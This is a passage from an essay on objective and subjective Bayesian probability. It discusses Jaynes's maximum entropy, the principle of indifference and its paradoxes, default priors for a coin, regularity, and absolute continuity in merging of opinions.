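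### Jaynes and the mind projection fallacy

Jaynes agreed with de Finetti that probabilities are not physical properties of things. In *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, published posthumously in 2003, he compares two sentences, "There is noise in the room" and "The room is noisy". The first asserts that something exists, while the second expresses how the room seems to the speaker. They look alike in English, and Jaynes used the name "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of reading the second kind as the first. For him, "The probability of heads is 0.5" describes what somebody knows about the coin, even though it sounds like a description of the coin itself.

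Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, took this idea from Jaynes and illustrates it with a biased coin in *Probability is in the Mind*. Suppose you know that the coin is biased, but not which way or by how much. Your credence in heads should be 0.5, even though that is the one value the coin's long-run frequency of heads cannot have. A robot that sees well and knows physics might watch the same toss and predict the result with 90% accuracy. You and the robot have different information, and Yudkowsky thinks there is no further "real" probability that either of you could get wrong.

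Jaynes called a probability "subjective" because it describes a state of knowledge, and "objective" because it should not depend on the user's personality. He meant the state of knowledge of anyone who has the same information and reasons by the same rules, leaving out hopes, fears and value judgements. An engineer's opinion that a machine is reliable may be very valuable, but a statistician should use the calculations of stress and wear that led to it. Jaynes thought that purely personal probabilities belonged to psychology.

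His simplest argument for a particular number uses relabelling:

1. Suppose there are $n$ possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and your information gives you no reason to prefer any of them.
2. Swap the labels of the first two. You now have a second problem, but your information about it is exactly the same, labels included.
3. Consistency requires the same probabilities in both problems, so the possibility now labelled 1 must get the probability that the old number 1 had.
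4. The possibility now labelled 1 is the old number 2. The two therefore have equal probabilities.
5. The same argument applies to every other pair, so each possibility has probability $1/n$.

According to the principle of indifference, equal ignorance requires equal probabilities. If an urn contains ten numbered balls, three of them black, and we have no reason to expect one ball to be drawn rather than another, each ball has a probability of 1/10, so the probability of drawing a black ball is 3/10. We can get this result without observing a frequency or consulting our feelings.

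*Probability is Subjectively Objective* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a position that sounds almost the same. Probabilities exist in minds, but we can't change them by wishing. In a lottery with a hundred million tickets, people don't win more often by giving their own ticket a 0.9 probability of winning. The probability also doesn't feel optional to the person calculating it, because they are thinking about lottery balls, not their own brain. Yudkowsky therefore calls probability "subjectively objective".

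But Yudkowsky also grants that a person born with the 0.9 prior would defend it just as we defend ours. When we judge their prior to be terrible, we have to use our own. Jaynes wanted an argument that the ticket holder could not reject without being inconsistent. The relabelling argument is meant to be one, provided the ticket holder knows nothing that sets their ticket apart. Yudkowsky's phrase describes well what it is like to hold a probability, but de Finetti could have accepted it, and it does not show that only one probability is correct.

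### A die with an average of 4.5

The relabelling argument needs symmetrical information. Suppose we know instead that the expected roll of a six-sided die is 4.5, where a fair die would have 3.5. Infinitely many sets of probabilities have that average. Jaynes's rule is to choose the set with the greatest entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i\log p_i,$$

which measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the faces. Entropy is zero when one face is certain and greatest when all six are equally probable. By maximising it, we avoid favouring any face more than the known average forces us to.

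For a fixed average, the solution has the form

$$p_i=\frac{r^i}{r+r^2+\cdots+r^6},$$

so each face is $r$ times as probable as the one below it. An average of 4.5 requires $r\approx1.449$. The table compares the result with a fair die and with another die that also averages 4.5.

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 3.5 | 1.792 |
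| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 4.5 | 1.614 |
| Six favoured | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 4.5 | 1.498 |

Jaynes supports the rule by counting the possible sequences of $M$ rolls that average 4.5. A set of frequencies with entropy $H$ can come about in roughly $e^{M(H-H')}$ times as many ways as one with entropy $H'$. For 1,000 rolls, the sequences that match the maximum-entropy row outnumber those that match the bottom row by about $10^{50}$ to 1.

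That number matters only if we consider the individual sequences equally probable, which is the principle of indifference again. A die with a weight hidden opposite the six might well behave like the bottom row. Jaynes accepted that we should expect the maximum-entropy frequencies only if our information includes every constraint at work in the experiment. If the results keep disagreeing with those frequencies, we have discovered another constraint. He thought this had happened around 1900, when the methods of the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs predicted the wrong heat capacities. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, a central idea of quantum theory.

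Another difficulty is where the average comes from. A commenter on the essay *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* asks why the average of past results should become the expected value of the next one. If we roll a die once and get a six, the average so far is 6. The only distribution with an expected value of 6 makes a six certain on the next roll, which nobody should believe. To get from past rolls to an expected value we need a prior, which is what the method was supposed to supply.

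The rule also works only on what Jaynes called testable information, meaning we can check whether a given set of probabilities agrees with it. "The expected roll is 4.5" is testable. His example of untestable information is that a man named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100. This tells us something if we respect Jones's judgement. But Jaynes admitted that no known method could turn it into a prior, even though he demanded one prior for each state of information.

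### The cube and its side

Indifference can give contradictory probabilities for continuous quantities. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 0 and 2 centimetres long. How probable is it that the side is shorter than 1 centimetre?

Suppose a cube's side is between 0 and 2 centimetres long, and we want the probability that it is shorter than 1 centimetre. If equal ranges of length are equally probable, the answer is 1/2. But we could also describe the cube by the area of a face, which lies between 0 and 4 square centimetres. A side below 1 centimetre means an area below 1 square centimetre, so if equal ranges of area are equally probable, the answer is 1/4. If we use volume, which lies between 0 and 8 cubic centimetres, the same reasoning gives 1/8. The three answers cannot all be right, because all three descriptions refer to the same cubes.

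According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Roger White replies that we contradict ourselves only because we judged our evidence to be symmetrical over lengths and also over areas or volumes. Those judgements conflict before we assign any probabilities. This reply may save the principle of indifference from refutation, but we still need to know which judgement to give up.

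Jeffreys and Jaynes tried to find out by asking which changes to a problem should make no difference. If we know nothing about the scale of a length $x$, it shouldn't matter whether we measure it in centimetres or inches. Let $f(x)$ be the prior density, and let a change of units multiply every length by $q$. Our ignorance is the same in both units, so we should use the same function $f$ for both. Both descriptions must also give the same probability to the same range of actual lengths. Together these requirements mean that

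$$f(x)=q\,f(qx)\quad\text{for every } q>0,$$

and the only solutions are proportional to $1/x$. This prior gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a length is as likely to be between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4.

It works well on the encyclopedia's version of the puzzle, in which a square has a side between 1 and 4 centimetres. The probability that the side is less than 2 centimetres is $\log 2/\log 4=1/2$. The area is between 1 and 16 square centimetres, and the probability that it is less than 4 is $\log 4/\log 16$, also 1/2.

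The cube is harder, because its side can be arbitrarily close to 0. The total area under $1/x$ between 0 and 2 is infinite, so we can't scale it to 1 to get a probability distribution. We could set a minimum side, but the answer then depends on the minimum. If it is 0.01 centimetres, the probability of a side below 1 centimetre is 0.87. If it is a millionth of a centimetre, the probability is 0.95, and as the minimum approaches 0 the probability approaches 1. Requiring invariance rules out the three conflicting answers, but it doesn't give us another one unless we know something more about the cube.

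Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, goes further and argues that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone completely ignorant of the cube's size should have the same degree of belief that the side is below 1 centimetre as that it is below half a centimetre, or between half and 1. But the first probability must be the sum of the other two, so all three could be equal only if they were 0.

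Keynes had a similar worry about urns. One urn holds five white and five black balls, and another holds ten black and white balls in unknown proportions. Indifference gives a probability of 0.5 for drawing white from either, which doesn't seem to reflect how much less we know about the second urn. Some Bayesians would represent our opinion about the second urn by the whole interval from 0 to 1. Defenders of a single number can reply that evidence changes the two probabilities differently. If we draw a white ball from each urn and put it back, the probability of another white stays at 0.5 for the first urn but rises to 0.7 for the second, provided we started by considering every composition equally probable. This answers part of Keynes's worry, although the 0.7 depends on a further choice about which possibilities to treat as equally probable.

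### Three ways to know nothing about a coin

Bayes and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace would have chosen the flat prior, Beta(1,1), for observers 1 and 2. Jeffreys objected that this prior makes us too slow to generalise. Jaynes gives the example of a jar of an unknown chemical. When one small sample dissolves in water, we are confident that the rest will too, but with a flat prior the probability that the next sample dissolves is only 2/3.

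Jaynes derived a different prior by imagining a crowd of people whom conflicting newspapers have left in total confusion. Each has some credence $\theta$ in success. Now give everyone the same piece of evidence, which multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. Jaynes defined total confusion as the state in which this leaves the distribution of opinions in the crowd unchanged. Multiplying odds by a constant shifts their logarithm by a constant, so the crowd must be evenly spread over $\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. In terms of $\theta$, the density is proportional to

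$$\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)},$$

which we can write as Beta(0,0). Like $1/x$, it has infinite total area. Statisticians call such priors improper.

A general rule of Jeffreys gives another candidate. It sets the prior according to how sensitive the probabilities of the data are to the unknown quantity. For a fixed number of coin tosses, the rule gives Beta(½,½), which is also Bernardo's reference prior for this problem. A reference prior represents minimal prior information compared with what the experiment could provide.

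| Prior | Forecast after one head in one toss | Forecast after six heads in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 0.667 | 0.583 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½,½) | 0.750 | 0.591 |
| Jaynes, Beta(0,0) | no proper posterior | 0.600 |

After ten tosses the three forecasts are within 0.02 of one another, whereas observers 1 and 2 are 0.37 apart. If each observer had used any of the recognised defaults, they would have reported nearly the same number. After one toss, the choice of default matters a great deal.

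Jaynes thought the flat prior, Beta(1,1), suited someone who knows that both results are physically possible, because Beta(0,0) becomes Beta(1,1) after one head and one tail. By the same reasoning, he would have accepted observer 1's prior if the nine imaginary tosses behind it had been real.

According to Bandyopadhyay and Brittan, Bernardo calls an analysis objective only in the sense that it depends solely on the assumed statistical model. Researchers may keep their personal priors, and readers can compare the personal posterior with the reference one. This convention is sensible, and its results can have a known error rate. Jaynes found that the 90% ranges from his prior for a coin nearly match the shortest 90% confidence intervals, which are constructed to contain the true value in at least 90% of repeated experiments.

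But the model includes the plan of the experiment, so the prior can depend on when the experimenter intended to stop. Suppose the experimenter had decided to stop at the sixth head, and this happened to take ten tosses. Jeffreys's rule then produces a different prior, and the forecast becomes 0.571 instead of 0.591, although the coin landed exactly the same way. Bernardo's defence is that a reference posterior describes what we could say if we knew very little compared with what we could learn from this experiment, so a different experiment changes the question. But then the posterior doesn't measure how much the tosses alone support a hypothesis. Improper priors can cause a worse problem. In 1973 the statisticians Dawid, Stone and Zidek published cases in which two apparently legitimate ways of calculating the same posterior give different results, which cannot happen with proper priors.

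### Known chances and the likelihood ratio

Chance matching avoids the problem of ignorance because it applies when we know something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, your initial credence in an event, supposing that its chance is $c$, should be $c$, provided you suppose nothing else that gives further information about the event. The proviso is needed because someone who knows that a fair coin landed heads should not have a credence of 0.5 in heads.

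Observers 1 and 2 can both obey this principle. It determines how probable heads would be if the chance were 0.65, but not how probable it is that the chance is 0.65. De Finetti thought his theorem about exchangeable events made the principle unnecessary even for the first task.

Known frequencies sometimes supply the prior. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan give the example of a chest X-ray for tuberculosis. The X-ray is positive for 73.33% of people who have the disease and 2.85% of people who don't, and a 1987 survey found 9.3 cases per 100,000 people. For someone picked at random from that population, a positive result raises the probability of tuberculosis from 0.000093 to 0.0024. This posterior is a good candidate for a measurement because it estimates how often people with positive X-rays have the disease.

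Suppose a different patient comes from a clinic where 10% of people with the same symptoms have tuberculosis. If the X-ray is equally accurate there, the same positive result gives a probability of 74%. The posteriors differ by a factor of about 300, but the likelihood ratio is $0.7333/0.0285=25.7$ in both cases. The ratio is the part of the calculation that doesn't depend on the prior, and it measures how well the result discriminates between two hypotheses.

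Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, points out that the ratio is only as objective as the likelihoods in it. For observers 1 and 2, six heads in ten tosses favoured a chance of 0.6 over 0.3 by a factor of 6.8. That figure assumes ten independent tosses. If a faulty recorder had written down every toss twice, there would have been only three heads in five tosses, and the factor would be 2.6. Two people who disagree about the recorder will therefore disagree about the ratio, even if both are open-minded about the coin.

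Sprenger argues that people so often agree on likelihoods because they suppose the hypothesis is true and match their credence to the chance the event would then have. For example, everyone who supposes that a die is perfectly fair gives two sixes in two rolls a probability of 1/36. That probability would be correct even if no perfectly fair die existed, so it doesn't describe a chance in our world. People are agreeing about what follows from a model, and the model can be wrong. An engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance has to correct the answer before firing, and Sprenger thinks Bayesian results need the same caution.

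The prior also matters when a hypothesis covers many possibilities. "The chance of heads is 0.5" gives the data a definite probability, but "the coin is biased" does not, because it doesn't specify the size of the bias. To compare the two, we have to average the probability of the data over the possible biases, using a prior to weight them. The ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities for the data is called a Bayes factor. Six heads in ten tosses favour a fair coin over a biased one by a factor of 2.3 with a flat prior, 5.2 with observer 2's prior, and 27 with observer 1's. On a common scale that Sprenger reproduces in *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, these count as anecdotal, moderate and strong evidence. Reporting only the Bayes factor therefore doesn't remove opinion from the result.

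### When do two people have the same information?

Bandyopadhyay and Brittan call uniqueness a dogma, along with the claim that all scientific inference is "logical", meaning deductive or probabilistic. They argue against the second claim by distinguishing evidence from belief. The positive X-ray is strong evidence of tuberculosis, even though we should still believe that the randomly chosen person is healthy. They add that a likelihood ratio is not a probability, so weighing evidence falls outside the logic that Jaynes had in mind. The distinction is useful, but that conclusion doesn't follow. A likelihood ratio is one probability divided by another, so anyone who has the probabilities can calculate it, and Jaynes could accept both the likelihood ratio of 25.7 and the posterior probability of 0.0024.

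Bandyopadhyay and Brittan's objection to uniqueness is more serious. Uniqueness applies only to people with the same background information, and they doubt that anyone can say what that means without begging the question. Keynes observed that a stranger might use post office statistics to estimate how likely Keynes was to post a letter without a stamp, but that these statistics were of little use to Keynes himself, who had vaguer but more important knowledge of his own habits. The philosopher Jon Williamson replies that vague knowledge can still set limits. If I know only that I am more absent-minded than average, my credence that I forgot the stamp should lie between the post office average and 1. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan answer that such limits don't provide the single number that uniqueness requires.

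They also imagine two scientists fitting a curve to data, who both believe that simpler equations deserve higher priors. One gives a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic priors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and the other gives them 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09. Each set respects the ranking, and the difference may come only from the scientists' mental make-up. A follower of Jaynes would say that mental make-up should have no influence, and that both scientists went beyond the information they shared. That is a fair reply to the example, but if we decide that two people must have had different information whenever their priors differ, uniqueness can never fail and so has no content. To be a substantial claim, it needs a separate test of whether two people have the same information, and nobody has one outside textbook problems about dice and urns.

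Philosophers also debate whether evidence fixes one correct credence without proposing a rule for finding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view that it does impermissive and the view that it doesn't permissive, and notes that an objective Bayesian need not be an impermissivist. An impermissivist can argue that if my evidence allows both 0.37 and 0.74, my choice between them is arbitrary, and I might as well toss a coin to decide what to believe. A permissivist can answer that the choice doesn't look arbitrary to me, because given my prior, I expect 0.37 to be the most accurate number. Yudkowsky's remarks about the lottery fit this answer well. The answer explains why I don't change my mind whenever I meet someone with a different prior, but it gives neither of us any reason to think that our own prior is the better guide.

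The blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* says that arguments about whether everyone should share an entire prior are hard to find. Some people assert without argument that beliefs should differ only when information does, and others are not persuaded. The relabelling argument is better than assertion, but it covers only symmetrical cases. A single correct probability is plausible for a draw from an urn of numbered balls, but much less so for general relativity, where nobody has a list of equally supported alternatives to start from.

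In 2017, Andrew Gelman and the statistician Christian Hennig proposed that statisticians stop using the words "objective" and "subjective" and name more specific virtues. They suggested replacing objectivity with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context. They also valued stability, meaning that conclusions should survive reasonable changes to the analysis.

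These terms describe the two observers' forecasts more informatively. Both observers are transparent, since they have stated their priors. With only ten tosses they lack consensus, and their conclusions are unstable because swapping one prior for the other doubles or halves the forecast. A default prior would improve consensus and perhaps impartiality. Its effect on correspondence to reality would depend on the coin's chance of heads. If the chance is 0.65, the forecast after ten tosses is off by 0.09 with observer 2's eccentric prior and by 0.07 with the flat prior. If the chance is 0.75, the errors are 0.01 and 0.17 respectively.

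## What a prior must not rule out: absolute continuity

Observers 1 and 2 may not need a rule for choosing between their priors if they keep tossing the coin. Savage thought that, under certain conditions, enough evidence would make the choice unimportant. People often summarise those conditions by saying that the prior must not rule out the truth. That requirement is clear enough for a short list of hypotheses, but it can mean several things for an unknown chance, which could be any number between 0 and 1. The two observers' priors meet the requirement in some of these senses but not others.

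### Cromwell's rule and regularity

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to give a prior of 0 or 1 to anything except logical truths and falsehoods. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a letter of 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is green cheese. Suppose astronauts return with samples that favour cheese by a factor of a billion. Someone who began with a credence of one in a million now has odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of cheese. Someone who began at 0 is still at 0, because

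$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H\text{ and }E)}{P(E)}\le\frac{P(H)}{P(E)}=0$$

for any evidence $E$ with positive probability.

Philosophers call a similar principle regularity. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, states it as the claim that a rational person has credence 0 in a proposition only if it is false in every possibility they still entertain. Its best-known defenders are David Lewis and Brian Skyrms. Lewis argued that a person who broke the principle would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions whatever the evidence. Skyrms argued that someone with credence 0 in a proposition should consider $0 a fair price at which to sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true, even though they could lose a dollar and cannot gain anything. Easwaran replies that they can refuse the bet for that reason. Accepting and refusing have the same expected gain, 0, but a person's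 state of belief also includes which outcomes they consider possible, and this can decide between the two.

Regularity also has a mathematical problem. For any whole number $n$, fewer than $n$ mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability above $1/n$, because $n$ of them would add up to more than 1. For example, at most two can have a probability above 1/3. Every positive probability is above $1/n$ for some $n$, so we could list all the hypotheses with positive probability by taking $n=2,3,4,\ldots$ and adding the new ones at each step. But Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the numbers between 0 and 1. Any prior must therefore give probability 0 to nearly all the possible chances of heads. De Finetti did not require countable additivity, but the result holds without it, because the argument adds up only finitely many probabilities at a time.

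Easwaran illustrates the problem with a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. For every $n$, the vertical line through the middle lies inside a strip covering $1/n$ of the board, so the probability that the dart's centre lands on the line is at most $1/n$. If that probability is an ordinary real number, it must be 0. The same is true of every other vertical line, yet the dart's centre has to land on one of them.

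One response, suggested by Pruss (2019) in *Regularity*, is to require positive probabilities only for countably many events, since a fixed language can describe only countably many situations. We can always meet this requirement by numbering the nonempty describable events, picking one outcome from the $n$th event and giving it a weight of $1/2^n$. An observer who did this for the coin would give positive probability to a chance of exactly 0.65 and to every other chance that anyone could describe, but the coin's actual chance might be one that nobody can describe.

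Lewis and Skyrms preferred to allow infinitesimal credences, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected with the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Let $x$ be the probability that every toss lands heads. This requires heads on the first toss, which has probability 1/2, and then heads on all the rest. The remaining tosses form a sequence just like the original, so the probability that they all land heads is also $x$. Therefore $x=x/2$, which makes $x$ equal to 0 even if infinitesimals are allowed. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that we can keep regularity by giving up the assumption that dropping the first toss leaves the probability unchanged.

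Even if Howson is right, infinitesimals would not help anyone learn the coin's chance. Easwaran shows that evidence can raise a hypothesis's credence from infinitesimal to ordinary only if the evidence had an infinitesimal or zero probability. For observers 1 and 2, no finite string of tosses has such a probability.

### Possible and impossible sequences

Since some possibilities must have probability 0, it matters which ones. We can compare two probability distributions over infinite sequences of tosses by checking which events each gives probability 0. An event here is any set of sequences, such as the set in which the frequency of heads tends to 0.65.

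- $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if every event to which $P$ gives probability 0 also has probability 0 under $Q$.
- $P$ and $Q$ are mutually absolutely continuous if this holds in both directions, so that they give probability 0 to exactly the same events.
- $P$ and $Q$ are mutually singular if some event has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other.

The laws of a 0.65 coin and a fair coin are mutually singular, because the frequency of heads almost surely tends to 0.65 under the first and to 0.5 under the second.

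An observer, Ann, gives a credence of 1/2 to each of these two coins, so her predictive distribution is the average of their laws. If the average gives an event probability 0, both laws do too, so the law of the 0.65 coin is absolutely continuous with respect to Ann's distribution. Her distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to that law, because she gives probability 1/2 to the event that the frequency tends to 0.5, which has probability 0 under the law of the 0.65 coin.

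Bob is 99% sure that the coin is fair and gives the other 1% to the 0.65 coin. His distribution and Ann's are mutually absolutely continuous, even though their credences are far apart. Carol divides her credence equally between a fair coin and a 0.3 coin. Her distribution and Ann's are not mutually singular, because both include the fair coin. But each also includes a coin that the other rules out, so neither distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

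Absolute continuity is a demanding condition. *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) explains that if $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, any statistic that converges to some value almost surely under $P$ must converge to the same value almost surely under $Q$. This applies to the frequency of heads, the frequency of heads after two tails, and every other statistic computed from the sequence of tosses.

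A weaker requirement is that the observer gives positive probability to every finite string of tosses. The corresponding relation, local absolute continuity, compares what two distributions make possible in the first $n$ tosses, for each $n$ separately. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how little this guarantees, using two coins whose chances of heads are 2/3 and 1/3. Both laws give every string of $n$ tosses a probability of at least $1/3^n$, yet they are mutually singular over infinite sequences.

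Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, make the same distinction for repeated games. If the players meet only a fixed number of times, absolute continuity is a harmless assumption that just ensures they can update by Bayes's theorem. In an endless game the assumption is stronger, because it also covers events that nobody could observe in a finite time.

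Such events matter even though every real observer stops after finitely many tosses, because their probabilities reflect a trend in the probabilities of events that depend on only finitely many tosses. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) explains that if $Q$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, there is a sequence of these finite events whose probability shrinks to 0 under $P$ but stays above some fixed positive level under $Q$. For a fair coin and a 0.65 coin, one such sequence is the event that at least 57.5% of the tosses land heads, taken for more and more tosses. After 100 tosses, its probability is about 7% for the fair coin and 94% for the other. After 1,000 tosses, it is about one in a million for the fair coin and nearly 1 for the other.

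Someone who is certain that the coin is fair will never see a finite string of tosses they had called impossible, and will still forecast a 0.5 probability of heads after a million tosses with 65% heads. Miller and Sanchirico call this person's distribution highly "opinionated" over infinite sequences, although it looks impartial because it gives all strings of the same length the same probability.

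### Four conditions

We can now separate four conditions that people might have in mind when they say that a prior does not rule out the truth:

1. The true data law has positive prior probability. This is the "grain of truth" condition.
2. The data law is absolutely continuous with respect to the observer's predictive distribution.
3. Two observers' predictive distributions are mutually absolutely continuous.
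4. The prior over a parameter, such as the chance of heads, has a density that is positive around the true value.

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer applied it to players who each give positive probability to the strategy their opponent is actually using.

Condition 1 implies condition 2. Suppose an observer gives the data law $Q$ a prior probability $w>0$. Their predictive distribution is then

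$$P=wQ+(1-w)R,$$

where $R$ averages over all the other hypotheses. If $P$ gives an event probability 0, then $wQ$ must give it 0 as well, and since $w$ is positive, so must $Q$.

Condition 4 does not imply condition 2. Observer 1's prior density is small at 0.65, about 0.005, but positive there and at every nearby value. However, observer 1's predictive distribution gives probability 0 to the event that the frequency of heads tends to exactly 0.65, because a smooth prior gives each exact chance of heads probability 0. The law of a 0.65 coin gives the same event probability 1, so the two distributions are mutually singular. As with the dart, observer 1 is certain that the frequency will settle somewhere but has credence 0 in each particular value.

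Condition 2 fails for nearly every possible coin, whatever prior we choose. QuantEcon notes that for independent tosses with a fixed chance, condition 2 holds only if the prior gives positive probability to the exact true chance, which is condition 1. By the counting argument, a prior can do this for only countably many chances.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives tests that show these differences. They use the ratio of the observer's predictive probability of the tosses so far to the probability of those tosses under the data law. If the observer gives positive probability to every finite string, the ratio is never 0. Condition 2 holds if and only if, almost surely under the data law, the ratio does not tend to 0. If condition 1 holds, the ratio never falls below the prior probability of the data law. The table shows the ratio for three priors when the chance of heads is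 0.65 and exactly 65% of the tosses have landed heads.

| Tosses | Certain that the chance is 0.5 | Flat prior, Beta(1,1) | 1% on exactly 0.65, the rest flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | about $10^{-198}$ | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000 | below $10^{-19{,}000}$ | 0.0012 | 0.011 |

All three priors give positive probability to every finite string, but only the last satisfies conditions 1 and 2, and its ratio levels off at 0.01. The other two ratios tend to 0 at very different speeds. The flat prior's ratio falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, because this prior gives positive probability to every range of chances around 0.65, however narrow. Condition 4 therefore helps a lot even when conditions 1 and 2 fail.

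Condition 3 compares the observers with each other, not with the data law. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the condition for priors over a parameter, which must be mutually absolutely continuous. The predictive distributions are then mutually absolutely continuous too. If observer 1 gives an event probability 0, then the event has probability 0 under the law of a coin with chance $p$, except for values of $p$ in some set to which observer 1's prior gives probability 0. Observer 2's prior also gives that set probability 0, because both Beta densities are positive everywhere between 0 and 1. Observer 2 therefore gives the event probability 0 too.

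In QuantEcon's simulation, observer 1's probability for the exact sequence of 600 tosses was 0.017 times observer 2's. As the frequency of heads approaches 0.65, this ratio approaches $(0.35/0.65)^7$, or about 0.013. The ratio does not approach 0, although both observers' predictive distributions are singular to the law of the coin.

Two people can also satisfy condition 3 by sharing a mistake, for instance if both are certain that a 0.65 coin is fair. They can also both have a grain of truth without satisfying it. Ann and Carol each gave the fair coin's law a prior probability of 1/2, so both have a grain of truth if the coin is fair, but their predictive distributions are not mutually absolutely continuous.

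### Kakutani's dichotomy

For coins with a fixed chance, conditions 1 and 2 either both hold or both fail. A case where only one holds requires data whose distribution changes over time. QuantEcon gives an example using a 1948 theorem by Shizuo Kakutani.

Suppose the observations are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. An observer is certain that every observation has mean 0, but the $m$th observation actually has mean $\mu_m$, which gets closer to 0 as $m$ grows. Kakutani's theorem applies to any two distributions under which the observations are independent and, at each step, the same sets of values have probability 0. Over the whole sequence, two such distributions are either mutually absolutely continuous or mutually singular.

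To find out which, we measure the overlap between the two distributions at each step and multiply the overlaps together. The overlap is $\rho_m=\int\sqrt{f_m g_m}$, where $f_m$ and $g_m$ are the two densities. It is 1 if they are identical and less than 1 otherwise. The distributions over whole sequences are mutually absolutely continuous if the infinite product is positive and mutually singular if it is 0. For these bell curves $\rho_m=e^{-\mu_m^2/8}$, so

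$$\prod_{m=1}^{\infty}\rho_m=\exp\Big(-\frac18\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\mu_m^2\Big).$$

The distributions are mutually absolutely continuous if the squared means have a finite sum, and mutually singular otherwise. The sum is $c^2\pi^2/6$ when $\mu_m=c/m$, but it grows without limit when $\mu_m=c/\sqrt m$, because the squares are then $c^2/m$.

Someone who knows both distributions could also try to guess which one produced the data. The table gives the probability that the best guess is wrong when $c=2$.

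| Observations | Means $2/m$ | Means $2/\sqrt m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.007% |
| The whole infinite sequence | 10% | 0 |

If the $m$-th observation has mean $2/m$, even the whole sequence would not settle whether the means are 0 or $2/m$. The observer who expected means of 0 therefore satisfies condition 2, despite having given the true data law a prior probability of 0. If the means are instead $2/\sqrt m$, the whole sequence would settle the question, even though the observer is wrong about the millionth mean by only 0.002. Forecasts of the next observation can therefore get arbitrarily close to the truth while the distributions over whole sequences remain mutually singular.

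The same thing happens to observers 1 and 2. Kakutani's theorem does not apply to them directly, because they do not regard the tosses as independent. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) uses a more general result by Kabanov, Lipcer and Shiryaev. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ both give positive probability to every finite string of tosses. Then $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ if and only if, almost surely under $Q$, the squared Hellinger distances between their forecasts of each toss, given the earlier ones, have a finite sum. The Hellinger distance is roughly proportional to the gap between two forecasts when the gap is small.

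The gap between the two observers' forecasts is $7/(n+9)$, which shrinks like $c/m$. Its squares have a finite sum, so the forecasts approach each other fast enough for absolute continuity. The gap between either forecast and 0.65 comes mostly from chance variation in the tosses and is typically about $0.48/\sqrt n$, which shrinks like $c/\sqrt m$. Its squares have an infinite sum, so the forecasts approach 0.65 too slowly for absolute continuity.

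### How much the conditions assume

Miller and Sanchirico think that these conditions are stronger than they sound. There are uncountably many possible data laws, so a prior must give zero probability to some of them, which would seem dogmatic if there were only countably many. A grain of truth therefore requires the true law to belong to a countable set that the observer chose before seeing any data. In their view, this assumption accounts for most of the learning. They also ask us to imagine building two observers by randomly choosing each one's forecast after every possible string of results. We would have no reason to expect their forecasts to become more alike as the results accumulate.

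How serious this is depends on where the list of hypotheses comes from. D'Agostini's set-up specifies all six possible boxes, so a prior that gives each box 1/6 has a grain of truth whichever box somebody picks. A game against a stranger comes with no complete list of strategies. The coin is an intermediate case. Miller and Sanchirico accept that mutual absolute continuity can be reasonable when both observers assume independent tosses with a fixed but unknown chance of heads. But that assumption excludes nearly all the ways a sequence could behave, including the machine that strictly alternates heads and tails. Condition 4 has the same limitation, since a density around the true value makes sense only if the family of hypotheses contains the true law.

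Condition 1 implies condition 2, and there are no other implications among the four. The table shows which conditions observers 1 and 2 satisfy when the coin's chance is 0.65, and what kind of conclusion each condition supports.

| Condition | Satisfied? | Kind of conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The data law has positive prior probability | No | The observer's forecasts of the whole future approach the true probabilities; for a coin, the posterior probability of its exact chance also approaches 1 |
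| 2. The data law is absolutely continuous with respect to the predictive distribution | No | The observer's forecasts of the whole future approach the true probabilities |
| 3. The two predictive distributions are mutually absolutely continuous | Yes | The observers' forecasts of the whole future approach each other, almost surely under either observer's own distribution |
| 4. The prior density is positive around the true value | Yes | For a coin, the posterior concentrates around the true chance, and forecasts of the next toss approach it |

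## When the posterior converges to the truth

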